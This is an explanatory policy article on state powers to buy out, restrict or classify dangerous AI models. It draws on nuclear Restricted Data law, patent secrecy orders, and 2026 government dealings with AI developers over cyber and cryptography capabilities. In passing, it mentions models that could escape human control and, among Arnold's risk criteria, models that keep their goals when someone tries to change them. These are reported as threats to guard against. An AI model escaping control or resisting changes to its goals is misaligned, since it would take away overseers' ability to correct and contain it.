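# Should states be able to buy out or classify dangerous AI models?

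## What buying out or classifying an AI model would mean

A state buys out a technology when it pays for the rights to it, with or without the owner's consent. It classifies information when it legally restricts access to people it has cleared and punishes disclosure. Governments have long used both powers on private inventions. US law has denied patents on atomic weapons since the 1940s, and a 1952 statute lets the patent office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Some people now want comparable powers over dangerous AI models, meaning those that could escape human control or materially help someone cause mass harm, for instance through a cyberattack or a new weapon. Others think such powers would fail, or that no government should hold them.

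The question became practical in 2026. Anthropic, a US developer, built Mythos, a model that can find software security flaws unusually quickly, and withheld it from the public on safety grounds, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In June, the US government temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's most capable models. The research firm Gartner described this as the first such block on a model that customers were already using, according to Axios's *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

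### The parts of a model

The core of a model is its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. According to a 2024 report on open models by the NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, training on a great many examples sets these numbers, which determine what the model produces from any given input. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are the obvious target for a state that fears a particular model, since a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers.

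Training methods are harder to isolate. They include the design of the model, recipes for cleaning data, and techniques for refining a model after its main training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organization RAND, notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Someone who steals the weights can use the model at once, while someone who steals the methods must first train a model but can keep building better ones for years, given the chips, data and engineers. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model by training it on people's judgments of its answers. An adversary who had stolen that technique before its publication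 could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

Most users never have access to the weights or the methods. The leading US developers have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access over the internet, as Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. These developers can monitor how customers use a model, refuse some customers, or shut the model off. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, gives up these controls. The NTIA warned that users can remove the safeguards with some further training and share the result. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so an order to Mistral could not have recalled the copies.

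A model's outputs, which are the text, code or designs it returns, can also be dangerous. Some are dangerous in themselves, such as a working piece of attack software. A large collection of outputs can also be used to train another model to copy some of the original's abilities, which is called distillation. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, points out that distillation requires no access to the weights and costs far less than the original training. If a state locked up the weights but let the hosted service run, other developers could still use its outputs to copy some of the model's abilities.

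The law a state needs depends on whether it wants to control a finished model or the research behind it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), by two researchers at AI safety organizations, treats government approval for releasing models and classification of AI research as separate tools. A rule that keeps a finished model off the market doesn't prevent someone from publishing a paper that teaches others how to build one.

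### Why information differs from land

Unlike a farmer whose field is taken for a road, a developer would still have its model after a state took a copy of the weights. To deprive the developer of the model, officials would also need to order every remaining copy deleted and have some way of checking backups, rented cloud servers and outside testers' machines. The staff would still know how they made the model. A law can forbid them to share that knowledge, but it can't transfer the knowledge from them to the government.

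In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a writer under the name jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a company building the most advanced models, calls a seized model a depreciating asset. jhallard expects that it would trail the best commercial systems within a quarter, and might trail what capable hobbyists can run at home within a year. A small number of researchers would still be the ones who knew how to build its successor, and they could resign. These are one insider's guesses in a thought experiment, and they matter less if the state only wants to keep a model out of circulation than if it wants to use it.

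Ownership of information is also more fragile than ownership of land, because it can end when the information becomes public. AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets, valuable business information that the law protects only while the owner keeps it secret. Musser explains that they have little else because copyright does not cover weights, which come out of a mathematical process with no human author, and patents are available only for some narrowly defined inventions. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co*, a 1984 case on pesticide data, the right to exclude others is essential to property in a trade secret. A government could therefore destroy a model's value by publishing it, without removing anything from the developer's servers. It could also run its own copy in secret and leave the developer's business as it was. The US Constitution requires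 just compensation for a taking, which covers seizure of property and regulation severe enough to count as seizure, but courts have rarely had to decide what that means for secrets.

### Three aims

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains. People who want the state to take charge of a dangerous model may want any of three things.

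One aim of buying out or classifying a model is to keep its weights and methods from reaching criminals or rival states. A state with this aim could still let the developer run the model and make money from it.

Another aim is to stop use of the model. Secrecy alone will not do this, because the developer, or one employee, can misuse a model that nobody else has heard of. If the worry is that a model might escape human control, running it in a secure building still carries that risk. A state with this aim would want the model switched off or its harmful abilities blocked, and might want the weights deleted.

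The remaining aim is exclusive use, where the state keeps the model running but reserves its abilities for its own defense or attacks. A state can do this without buying a company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a US government could monopolize the computing power needed for advanced training, which would amount to banning such training outside its own project.

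Two people can both support a buyout but want opposite things from it, because a state that seeks exclusive use of a model has a reason to preserve it, while a state trying to stop its use would destroy it. Some calls for public ownership have little to do with either goal. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want models that serve democratic values instead of corporate profits, which is compatible with wide public access.

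### Five instruments

The broadest option is to classify models from the moment they are created. The precedent is Restricted Data, the US legal category for nuclear information. The Department of Energy's definition of *Restricted Data* covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Such data is called "born secret" because it is classified no matter who produced it, without an official having to decide. Ordinary US classification is much narrower. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it, which excludes a model that a company built for itself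 with its own money.

A secrecy order covers one invention. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows the defense agencies any application that raises security concerns. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Outside wars and declared emergencies, the order lasts at most a year, and each renewal requires a new finding by the agency. The applicant may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

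Compulsory acquisition transfers property to the state without the owner's consent. Congress did something close to this with atomic weapons. The U.S. Code revokes existing patents on them, with just compensation, and gives the government ownership of nuclear inventions made under its contracts. A negotiated purchase also transfers property to the state, but on terms both sides accept.

Under a release restriction, the developer keeps ownership and knowledge of the model, but the state limits who may use or receive it. *Responsibility follows control* describes two forms of restriction. The state stops the developer of an open-weight model from publishing the weights, and it stops the provider of a closed model from offering access.

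The table applies these patterns to AI. A legislature could write different terms.

| Instrument | Who owns the model afterwards | Who may use it | Who may know how the developer made it | Does the developer get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification from creation | The developer, with few rights left; the state, if a state contractor built it | People the state clears | People the state clears | Not for secrecy as such |
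| Secrecy order | The developer | The developer, if it discloses nothing; the state | The developer and anyone the state permits | It may claim for damage and for the state's use |
| Compulsory acquisition | The state | The state and anyone it licenses | Anyone the state tells, and the staff who remember | Yes; in the US, just compensation |
| Negotiated purchase | Usually the state; the contract decides | Whoever the contract allows | Whoever the contract allows, and the staff who remember | Yes, the agreed price |
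| Release restriction | The developer | The developer and approved users | The developer and anyone it tells | Usually not |

States can combine a buyout with classification. For example, a model that the government owns meets the ownership test in the executive order, so buying a model can make ordinary classification possible when it wasn't before.

### One company, five outcomes

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, trains a general-purpose model and finds in testing that it can discover unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, and can write working code to exploit them. The weights sit on Larkfield's servers. Sixty employees know how the model was trained, and five outside security firms have tried it. The same ability would let the makers of that software repair the flaws before an attacker found them. Mythos, a real model, also had both uses. Insurance Journal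 (2026) reported that the White House was creating a way for US agencies to use it to patch their own systems.

If Congress had already made such models secret from birth, Larkfield's weights and training notes would have been secret from the moment they existed, but nobody at Larkfield would have known until its tests revealed the ability. People who design a nuclear weapon know what they are designing. Nuclear law gives inventors 180 days to report an invention after they first have reason to believe it is useful in producing or using nuclear material. A similar rule would give Larkfield a deadline for coming forward, but could not take back what its staff and the security firms had already told other people. From then on, employees without clearance would lose access to their own work, and software makers would hear about flaws only through channels that the state opened. Larkfield might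 get some money. Nuclear inventors with no right to compensation may apply for an award under *42 USC 2187*.

Current law on secrecy orders would not cover Larkfield, because the process starts with a patent application and Larkfield has not filed one, relying instead on trade secrets. Congress could change the trigger to a report of dangerous test results. Larkfield would then keep its weights and could keep using the model in its own offices, and an agency would have to justify the order again each year. Whether Larkfield could sell access would be harder to settle. Customers of a hosted model never see the weights, but they could collect enough outputs to distill a copy, so an agency could plausibly treat the sale as disclosure.

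Under compulsory acquisition, the state would take the weights, order Larkfield to delete its copies, and owe it compensation. The state would have a model that works today, but not the team that knows how to maintain it. The sixty employees could train a successor at Larkfield or a competitor unless the law also barred them from sharing what they know or from doing the work.

A negotiated purchase could cover some of what seizure leaves out. For a price, Larkfield might hand over the weights, promise not to train a replacement, and lend the government its researchers for two years. But it might also refuse, and any contract would not bind a rival that found the same ability in its own model a month later.

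Under a release restriction, Larkfield would keep the model but lose part of its market. The rule might bar it from publishing the weights and limit hosted access to public agencies and vetted software makers, who could start on repairs right away. Larkfield would continue to earn money and improve the model. But the weights would stay on a private company's servers, where a spy or an angry employee could get at them.

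The disagreement over what should happen to Larkfield's model is mostly about four questions. Does the government have the legal authority to act, given the protections for speech and property? What must it pay, and how would anyone price a model its owner is not allowed to sell? Would the prospect of secrecy or seizure discourage companies from building useful models, or from reporting what they find in them? And how long could the model's ability be kept secret before theft, copying or independent rediscovery spread it?

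## The case for classifying dangerous AI from its creation, as with nuclear weapons

Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that a piece of information needs protection. Supporters of automatic secrecy think that decision comes too late for the most dangerous knowledge. If a scientist posts the design of a weapon online, an official who notices it the next day can't recall the copies. Supporters want Congress to describe such knowledge in advance, so that anything matching the description is secret from the start, whoever produced it.

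Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI research. They observe that governments tend to regulate a technology after a disaster, as when the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that people could similarly recover from an AI system that surpasses human intelligence, so they want controls on both research and finished models in place beforehand. They compare advances in algorithms to nuclear physics, and computer chips to the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Under their scheme, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify some kinds of AI research, including work done outside government. Researchers could publish their findings once the government had declassified them, and anyone who published sooner would face the same consequences as for disclosing other classified information.

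In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, Arnold (2025) worries mainly about espionage. Arnold, a political scientist, has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but thinks AI companies cannot defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service. The article cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI on attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. Arnold would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. For intermediate models, developers would have to disclose and test more, and the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. High-risk models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets. Their developers would use government-audited data centers and employ only people the government has cleared. A model's risk level would depend on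 abilities such as strategic planning, making decisions without supervision, and keeping its goals when someone tries to change them.

Neither plan copies nuclear law exactly. Mark and Scher would let agencies choose what to classify, and Arnold's tiers would require someone to measure a model before it became secret. Under an exact copy, Congress would define in a statute what is secret, and any method or model that met the definition would be secret from its creation, even if no official knew it existed.

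### Secrecy before the law

Physicists were the first to keep nuclear secrets. In December 1938, experiments in Berlin showed that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began in February 1939 to ask colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results. The plan let scientists submit papers to journals to establish credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. The first attempt failed, largely because of poor communication with the French. The US government's uranium committee wasn't interested in controls, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By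 June, the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed papers on nuclear fission before publication.

The most important paper they withheld showed that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is good evidence for early secrecy, because the researchers acted before officials took an interest and may have helped keep Germany from using graphite for the rest of the war. But the secrecy was imperfect. Scientists at Berkeley published a clue to the use of plutonium in weapons, which led to an official British protest. A Russian expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus were appearing in American journals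 and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

### How the Atomic Energy Acts work

Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Senator McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. After one witness told the Senate that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", Congress dropped the distinction and placed nearly all information about atomic energy in a single category, Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the first law, kept this category and expanded it to cover the design of weapons as well as their manufacture and use.

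Nuclear weapon design information is secret from its creation, so someone who works out a design alone from library books has created Restricted Data. The law doesn't forbid working out the design, only sharing it with anyone who lacks authorization. Quist points out that the inventor might not be allowed to keep the design without a security clearance.

The penalties depend on what the person intended or had reason to expect. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, disclosure intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can bring life imprisonment. Someone who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is "about to engage" in a violation. This power matters most to the argument for automatic secrecy, because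 a prison sentence comes after the secret is out. Prosecutions are rare. Mark and Scher explain that a trial may force the government to reveal more secrets, and that prosecutors often use espionage law instead to charge people who leak nuclear data.

Because everything within the definition starts out secret, officials mostly decide what to release. The 1946 Act allowed declassification only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". In 1954 Congress relaxed the test to allow publication that posed no "undue risk", partly because it wanted companies to build nuclear power stations. The following year, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge, began issuing permits that gave companies access to Restricted Data for civilian work. Supporters of AI classification can cite these permits as evidence that an industry can use secret knowledge without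 publishing it.

The Department of Energy, which now runs the system, sorts information largely by subject. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists areas that officials should presume secret, such as detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material. It also lists areas they should presume open, including mathematics, physics, engineering and most civilian reactor technology. Officials also consider whether information is already widely known, whether it would help terrorists, and whether the public would benefit from it. They may not classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, and they may not use classification to hide lawbreaking or restrain competition.

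The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify information that a private party generated without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce publicly that it has made such a decision, though it can leave out the details. New information within the definition is presumed secret until an official rules on it, so in practice "born secret" is a presumption that officials later confirm or lift.

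Officials found it hard to undo releasing too much, because they long understood the law to bar them from reclassifying Restricted Data. By the early 1980s, some of the information released since 1955 had helped other countries toward nuclear weapons more than officials had expected, and in 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some of it again.

### Private work under the Acts

Most private parties complied when the government asked. In March 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. According to Quist, the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. All four stopped,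 although the commission had earlier given them permits for it.

KMS Fusion, a private company that hoped to produce energy by using lasers to compress small pellets of hydrogen fuel, raised a harder problem. A hydrogen bomb also works by compressing such fuel until its nuclei fuse, so research meant for power stations could come close to weapons design. Quist dates the questions about a private fusion company's data to the late 1960s and early 1970s. Dual use is still a problem. Under the current regulations, fusion research that uses magnets to hold the fuel is presumed to be open, but laser fusion isn't on the list of open subjects.

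The Australian company Silex developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers, called Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. On June 26, 2001, the US Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. This was the first formal decision on private work under rules that the Department of Energy issued in 1998. New enrichment methods are an exception to secrecy from birth, because the department lets researchers work openly on most of them until a method shows "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. Quist remarks that such information becomes classified only at "adolescence".

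The law could also apply to a student's work. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. He wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better, since "almost any intelligent person" could design one. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute, according to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*. Born secrecy worked as its supporters intend, but the case also supported Phillips's point, because another student could still read the same books.

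These cases are weak evidence that the same rule would work for AI. The government dealt with a few people and companies it could identify, and some of them needed its permission to work. A researcher with an idea for training a model needs no permit and may be unknown to any agency.

### The magazine that refused

Quist knows of only one lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party who would not comply. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced together an explanation of how the weapon works. The magazine wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The government sued, and on March 9 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication.

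Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a column for the *New York Law Journal*, noted that under the government's theory it had to prove only that the article contained Restricted Data and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute specifies. It didn't have to show that anyone had leaked the information or that any official had ever classified it. The government admitted that some of the material was already public, but argued that public facts could become secret when someone combined them in a revealing way. Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, testified for the government that the manuscript described essential features of the hydrogen bomb that had not appeared in the public literature.

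In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information in its article and that other countries already had it or could get it. Judge Warren answered that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American test. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need advanced industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. In the late 1930s, French physicists had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and it took about a year for anyone to notice. Warren thought that even a delay could be valuable, because Germany's wartime rockets had come too late to change the outcome of the war.

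Warren's central argument compared the harm from two possible mistakes. US courts presume that a ban on speech before publication is unconstitutional, and he acknowledged that a mistaken ban would seriously harm press freedom. But a later court or legislature could repair that harm, whereas mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war, which nobody could repair. Supporters of AI classification can make the same argument if they expect AI to cause harm on a similar scale. The argument's weakness is that it takes little account of how likely the disaster is. If the feared disaster is large enough, the argument could justify suppressing almost any technical article, however little the article would contribute to the danger.

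Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators, since the government wanted to remove only certain technical passages, but they did not settle. While an appeal was pending, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the appeal was dismissed on October 1. Parker (2009) recounts in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

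Warren had expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court ever decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's knowledge secret from the moment it is created, and a district court's opinion does not bind other courts. The injunction kept one magazine from publishing for less than seven months, but it couldn't stop other people from putting the same facts together.

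### Models that may already be secret

Some AI models may already fall under the Atomic Energy Acts. Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data. It would not matter if the model had assembled the instructions from public sources, since Morland had done much the same. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer in order to examine the model's outputs.

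A file of model weights is harder to compare with the legal definition than a written answer that describes a weapon. Zhang and Henderson think that the weights, or perhaps only some of them, might be born secret if users could retrieve nuclear information from them. The Code of Federal Regulations gives this view some support, because it separates information from the medium that holds it and treats anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information as classified matter. A weights file that stored a bomb design would then have much the same status as a hard drive with the design on it.

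But a capable model might produce a design that was never in its training data by reasoning from ordinary physics, as Phillips did. It's unclear whether its weights "contain" that design. A physics textbook doesn't contain every device a clever student could invent after reading it, and nobody treats the textbook as a weapons secret. If the ability to derive a secret were enough to classify a model, getting better at physics could make a model classified, even if its developer had removed all nuclear material from the training data.

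The law might also treat hosted and open-weight models differently. The developer of a hosted model can filter what users receive. Zhang and Henderson suggest that, if such a filter worked, the dangerous outputs would be secret but the model itself might not be. Such filtering is extremely difficult for an open-weight model. On this reading, a company might lawfully sell access to a model whose weights it could not lawfully publish. The hosted model's legal status would still depend on how well its filter worked, and Zhang and Henderson describe current safeguards as fairly porous.

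A prosecutor would also have to prove that the defendant intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had "reason to believe" it would. Zhang and Henderson think Warren inferred the magazine's state of mind largely from how dangerous the article was. They add that AI companies have publicly warned that their models might soon pose nuclear risks, and that a court could treat these warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. If so, the law would give developers a reason to keep quiet about dangers they discover.

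The Acts concern nuclear weapons and nuclear material, so they would not cover most of the models that worry supporters of classification, such as one that could help design a virus or attack a power grid. Larkfield's model, which finds flaws in software, would not be Restricted Data. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has authority to classify AI research in general, and that Congress would have to grant it.

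### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

A person who knows how to build an atomic bomb still needs uranium or plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who led the wartime bomb project, testified in November 1945 that obtaining the material had been harder than building the weapon. Nuclear secrecy was therefore backed by a physical barrier, whereas a stolen set of AI model weights is already a finished product. Mark and Scher note that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicized reports of any other group having one, and they suggest that secrecy may have contributed indirectly. The scarcity of material could explain much of this limited spread.

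Nuclear secrets also came from a small number of places. Quist explains that for years after the war, most American information about atomic energy originated in government facilities, and the government owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country. The born-secret rule therefore applied mostly to work the government already controlled. AI research takes place largely in private companies and universities, many of which publish their results. Supporters can reply that much of nuclear physics was also public before the war, but the later steps were still worth protecting, and that the same could be true of future AI methods even if past ones are widely published.

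The breadth of the subject is a harder problem. A technique that makes a model better at finding software flaws may also make it better at writing ordinary programs. In 1946, Congress couldn't separate basic science from weapons know-how even within one field of physics. An AI statute would have to separate dangerous from harmless uses of methods that serve both. Under the nuclear regulations, mathematics and engineering are presumed to be open, and most AI methods combine the two. An AI law with the same exemption would miss much of what Mark and Scher want to control. Without the exemption, a graduate student could commit a crime by presenting a faster training method at a conference.

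The rule for uranium enrichment suggests a compromise of leaving research open until tests show that a method gives models a specified dangerous ability. Most AI research would then remain unrestricted. But someone would have to run the tests before publication, and a researcher who saw no reason for concern might publish first, which automatic secrecy is meant to prevent.

Supporters could answer the scarcity objection by comparing advanced chips to fissile material, as Mark and Scher do in passing. Training the most capable models takes many of these chips, and a government can track chip shipments more easily than the spread of ideas. A spy who stole a training method would still need the chips to use it, so even imperfect secrecy could be useful.

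Mark and Scher do not rely on this reply. They concede that the barriers to building AI are much lower than those to building a bomb, and that better chips and algorithms may eventually let people do advanced work without huge data centers. They conclude that, without a robust classification scheme, it would be extremely difficult or even impossible to check that people were keeping AI research secret. Their concession also supports a stronger argument for secrecy. If a published method cuts the computing needed for a dangerous model by a factor of ten, many more groups can build that model, and controls on chips cannot reverse the change. This is the most persuasive version of the case, but it mainly justifies classifying methods that sharply reduce the hardware needed for training, rather than AI research as a whole. Keeping those methods secret also offers little protection once someone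 has stolen finished weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

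## The case for secrecy orders issued one at a time, as with patents

A narrower power would let the state keep a single dangerous invention secret after experts have examined it. If officials decided that disclosing a particular model or method would do serious harm, they would order the people who know about it to keep it secret for a fixed period, while everyone else in the field could go on publishing. The people under the order could appeal, and the government would pay them for their losses.

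Issuing secrecy orders one at a time avoids two problems with making a whole category of knowledge secret as soon as it exists. Congress wouldn't have to describe in advance which AI methods are dangerous, because officials would judge specific work that had already been done. People would also know when they were bound to secrecy. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student who designed a bomb from public sources, created a legal secret without anyone telling him so. An inventor under a secrecy order receives written notice, and US law punishes disclosure only by someone who knows about the order.

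### From application to order

The United States has issued such orders since the early 1950s under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Patent applications are a convenient place to look for dangerous inventions because applicants have to describe an invention well enough for another expert to reproduce it. The Patent Office normally publishes the description. If the head of a defense agency objects on security grounds, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025), and cannot weigh the agency's fears against the invention's value.

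Secrecy orders differ in severity. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy, explains in *Invention Secrecy* that the mildest only prohibit export and let the inventor disclose the invention for other legitimate business purposes. The strictest classify the application, and the inventor must store it securely and tell no one. A general order covers cases that fit neither pattern.

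An inventor who wants an order lifted before the yearly renewal decision must first petition the Patent Office to withdraw it. If the office refuses, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Someone who knowingly breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can lose the patent and any claim to compensation.

The law also stops inventors from avoiding review by filing abroad. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to seek a foreign patent on it, unless six months have passed since the US filing and no secrecy order is in force. An inventor who files abroad without a required license can lose the US patent.

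During the Second World War, the Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, which had no expiry date and which inventors had no right to appeal. It lifted most of them in bulk after the war. The 1951 Act added a one-year limit and a right of appeal, but suspended the limit during a national emergency. President Truman had declared one in December 1950, over the Korean War, and Congress did not end its legal effects until 1978. Orders under the Act could then run for another six months, so the one-year limit had no practical effect until 1979.

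### Temporary orders that rarely end

The annual limit has made little difference since then. The Patent Office's figures for fiscal 2020 to 2024, collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show that agencies renewed almost every secrecy order. "John Doe" orders are those imposed on private inventors who had no government support and whose work the government has no property interest in.

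| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

In 2021 the agencies lifted no secrecy orders. In 2024 they lifted 40 of the 6,155 in force at the start of the year, well under 1 percent. At that pace, lifting all the current orders would take about 160 years. Earlier years were similar. The total was 5,241 in fiscal 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and it still rose slightly in 2018, when agencies lifted 77 orders.

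An agency probably has little reason to let an order end. Renewal requires only a short finding that the danger continues, while an official who releases an invention might be blamed if an enemy later uses it. A mistaken renewal harms the inventor, and the public never learns about the invention it could have used.

However, these numbers are weaker evidence about unwilling inventors. Most orders cover work the government helped develop, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) points out, and a contractor designing a missile part for the Navy has little reason to object. Only 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024 were John Doe orders. The Navy and Air Force accounted for most of the jump in 2024, and about two-fifths of that year's new orders were export-control orders. The statistics don't show how long John Doe orders last, which would matter most to a private AI company.

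Inventors also can't easily tell in advance what will attract an order. The government keeps its current criteria secret, though a 1971 list of sensitive subjects and a redacted 2009 version are public. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) suggested that John Doe orders might be especially open to challenge as prior restraints (bans on speech before publication), but knew of no inventor who had brought such a case.

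In April 2012 the Patent Office asked the public whether it should also withhold patents whose publication would harm the nation's *economic* security. The idea had some appeal because foreign competitors can read published applications. But almost any valuable invention could help them, so a power meant for weapons could have covered ordinary commercial technology. Congress has not added economic security to the Act. Governments would be tempted to broaden an AI law in the same way, since the models that could help an attacker are often the ones that bring in the most money.

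### Two inventors and the code-breakers

Secrecy orders have faced their hardest test in cryptography, the science of protecting messages with codes. In April 1978 the Patent Office issued orders on two cryptographic inventions at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and some partners had developed a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio calls.

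Both men went to the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June, after his university protested to federal officials, and Nicolai's in October. The cases show that officials can correct a mistaken order within months, which is hard to do once a whole field is secret. But publicity seems to have helped the inventors more than the formal appeal did. Someone whose invention was harder to describe to a reporter, or who feared the penalties more, might have stayed silent.

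A House subcommittee held hearings in 1980 titled "The Government's Classification of Private Ideas". In its report that December, the committee questioned whether secrecy orders on private inventors were compatible with free speech, and criticized how hard it was for inventors to get compensation. Congress left the Act largely unchanged.

The NSA still worried about academic papers, which don't go through the Patent Office. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented.

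Voluntary review worked only if everyone who saw a paper cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new encryption methods, and Xerox agreed. But an outside reader already had a copy, which the programmer John Gilmore obtained and posted online.

### The unpublished discoveries of 2026

Something like this voluntary system has returned with AI. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

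Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI explained part of what had happened. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods. These weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's November 30 papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards.

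The two companies hold the findings, and the US government and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre know of them. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. The use of those channels doesn't establish that the discovery itself is classified, and none of the public statements mentions a secrecy order. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards.

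The government seems to have asked AI companies to stop some research, not just keep it secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says that all three stopped, Anthropic in October and the others in November. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for AI company researchers who do this work and give the agency a first look at new code-breaking discoveries.

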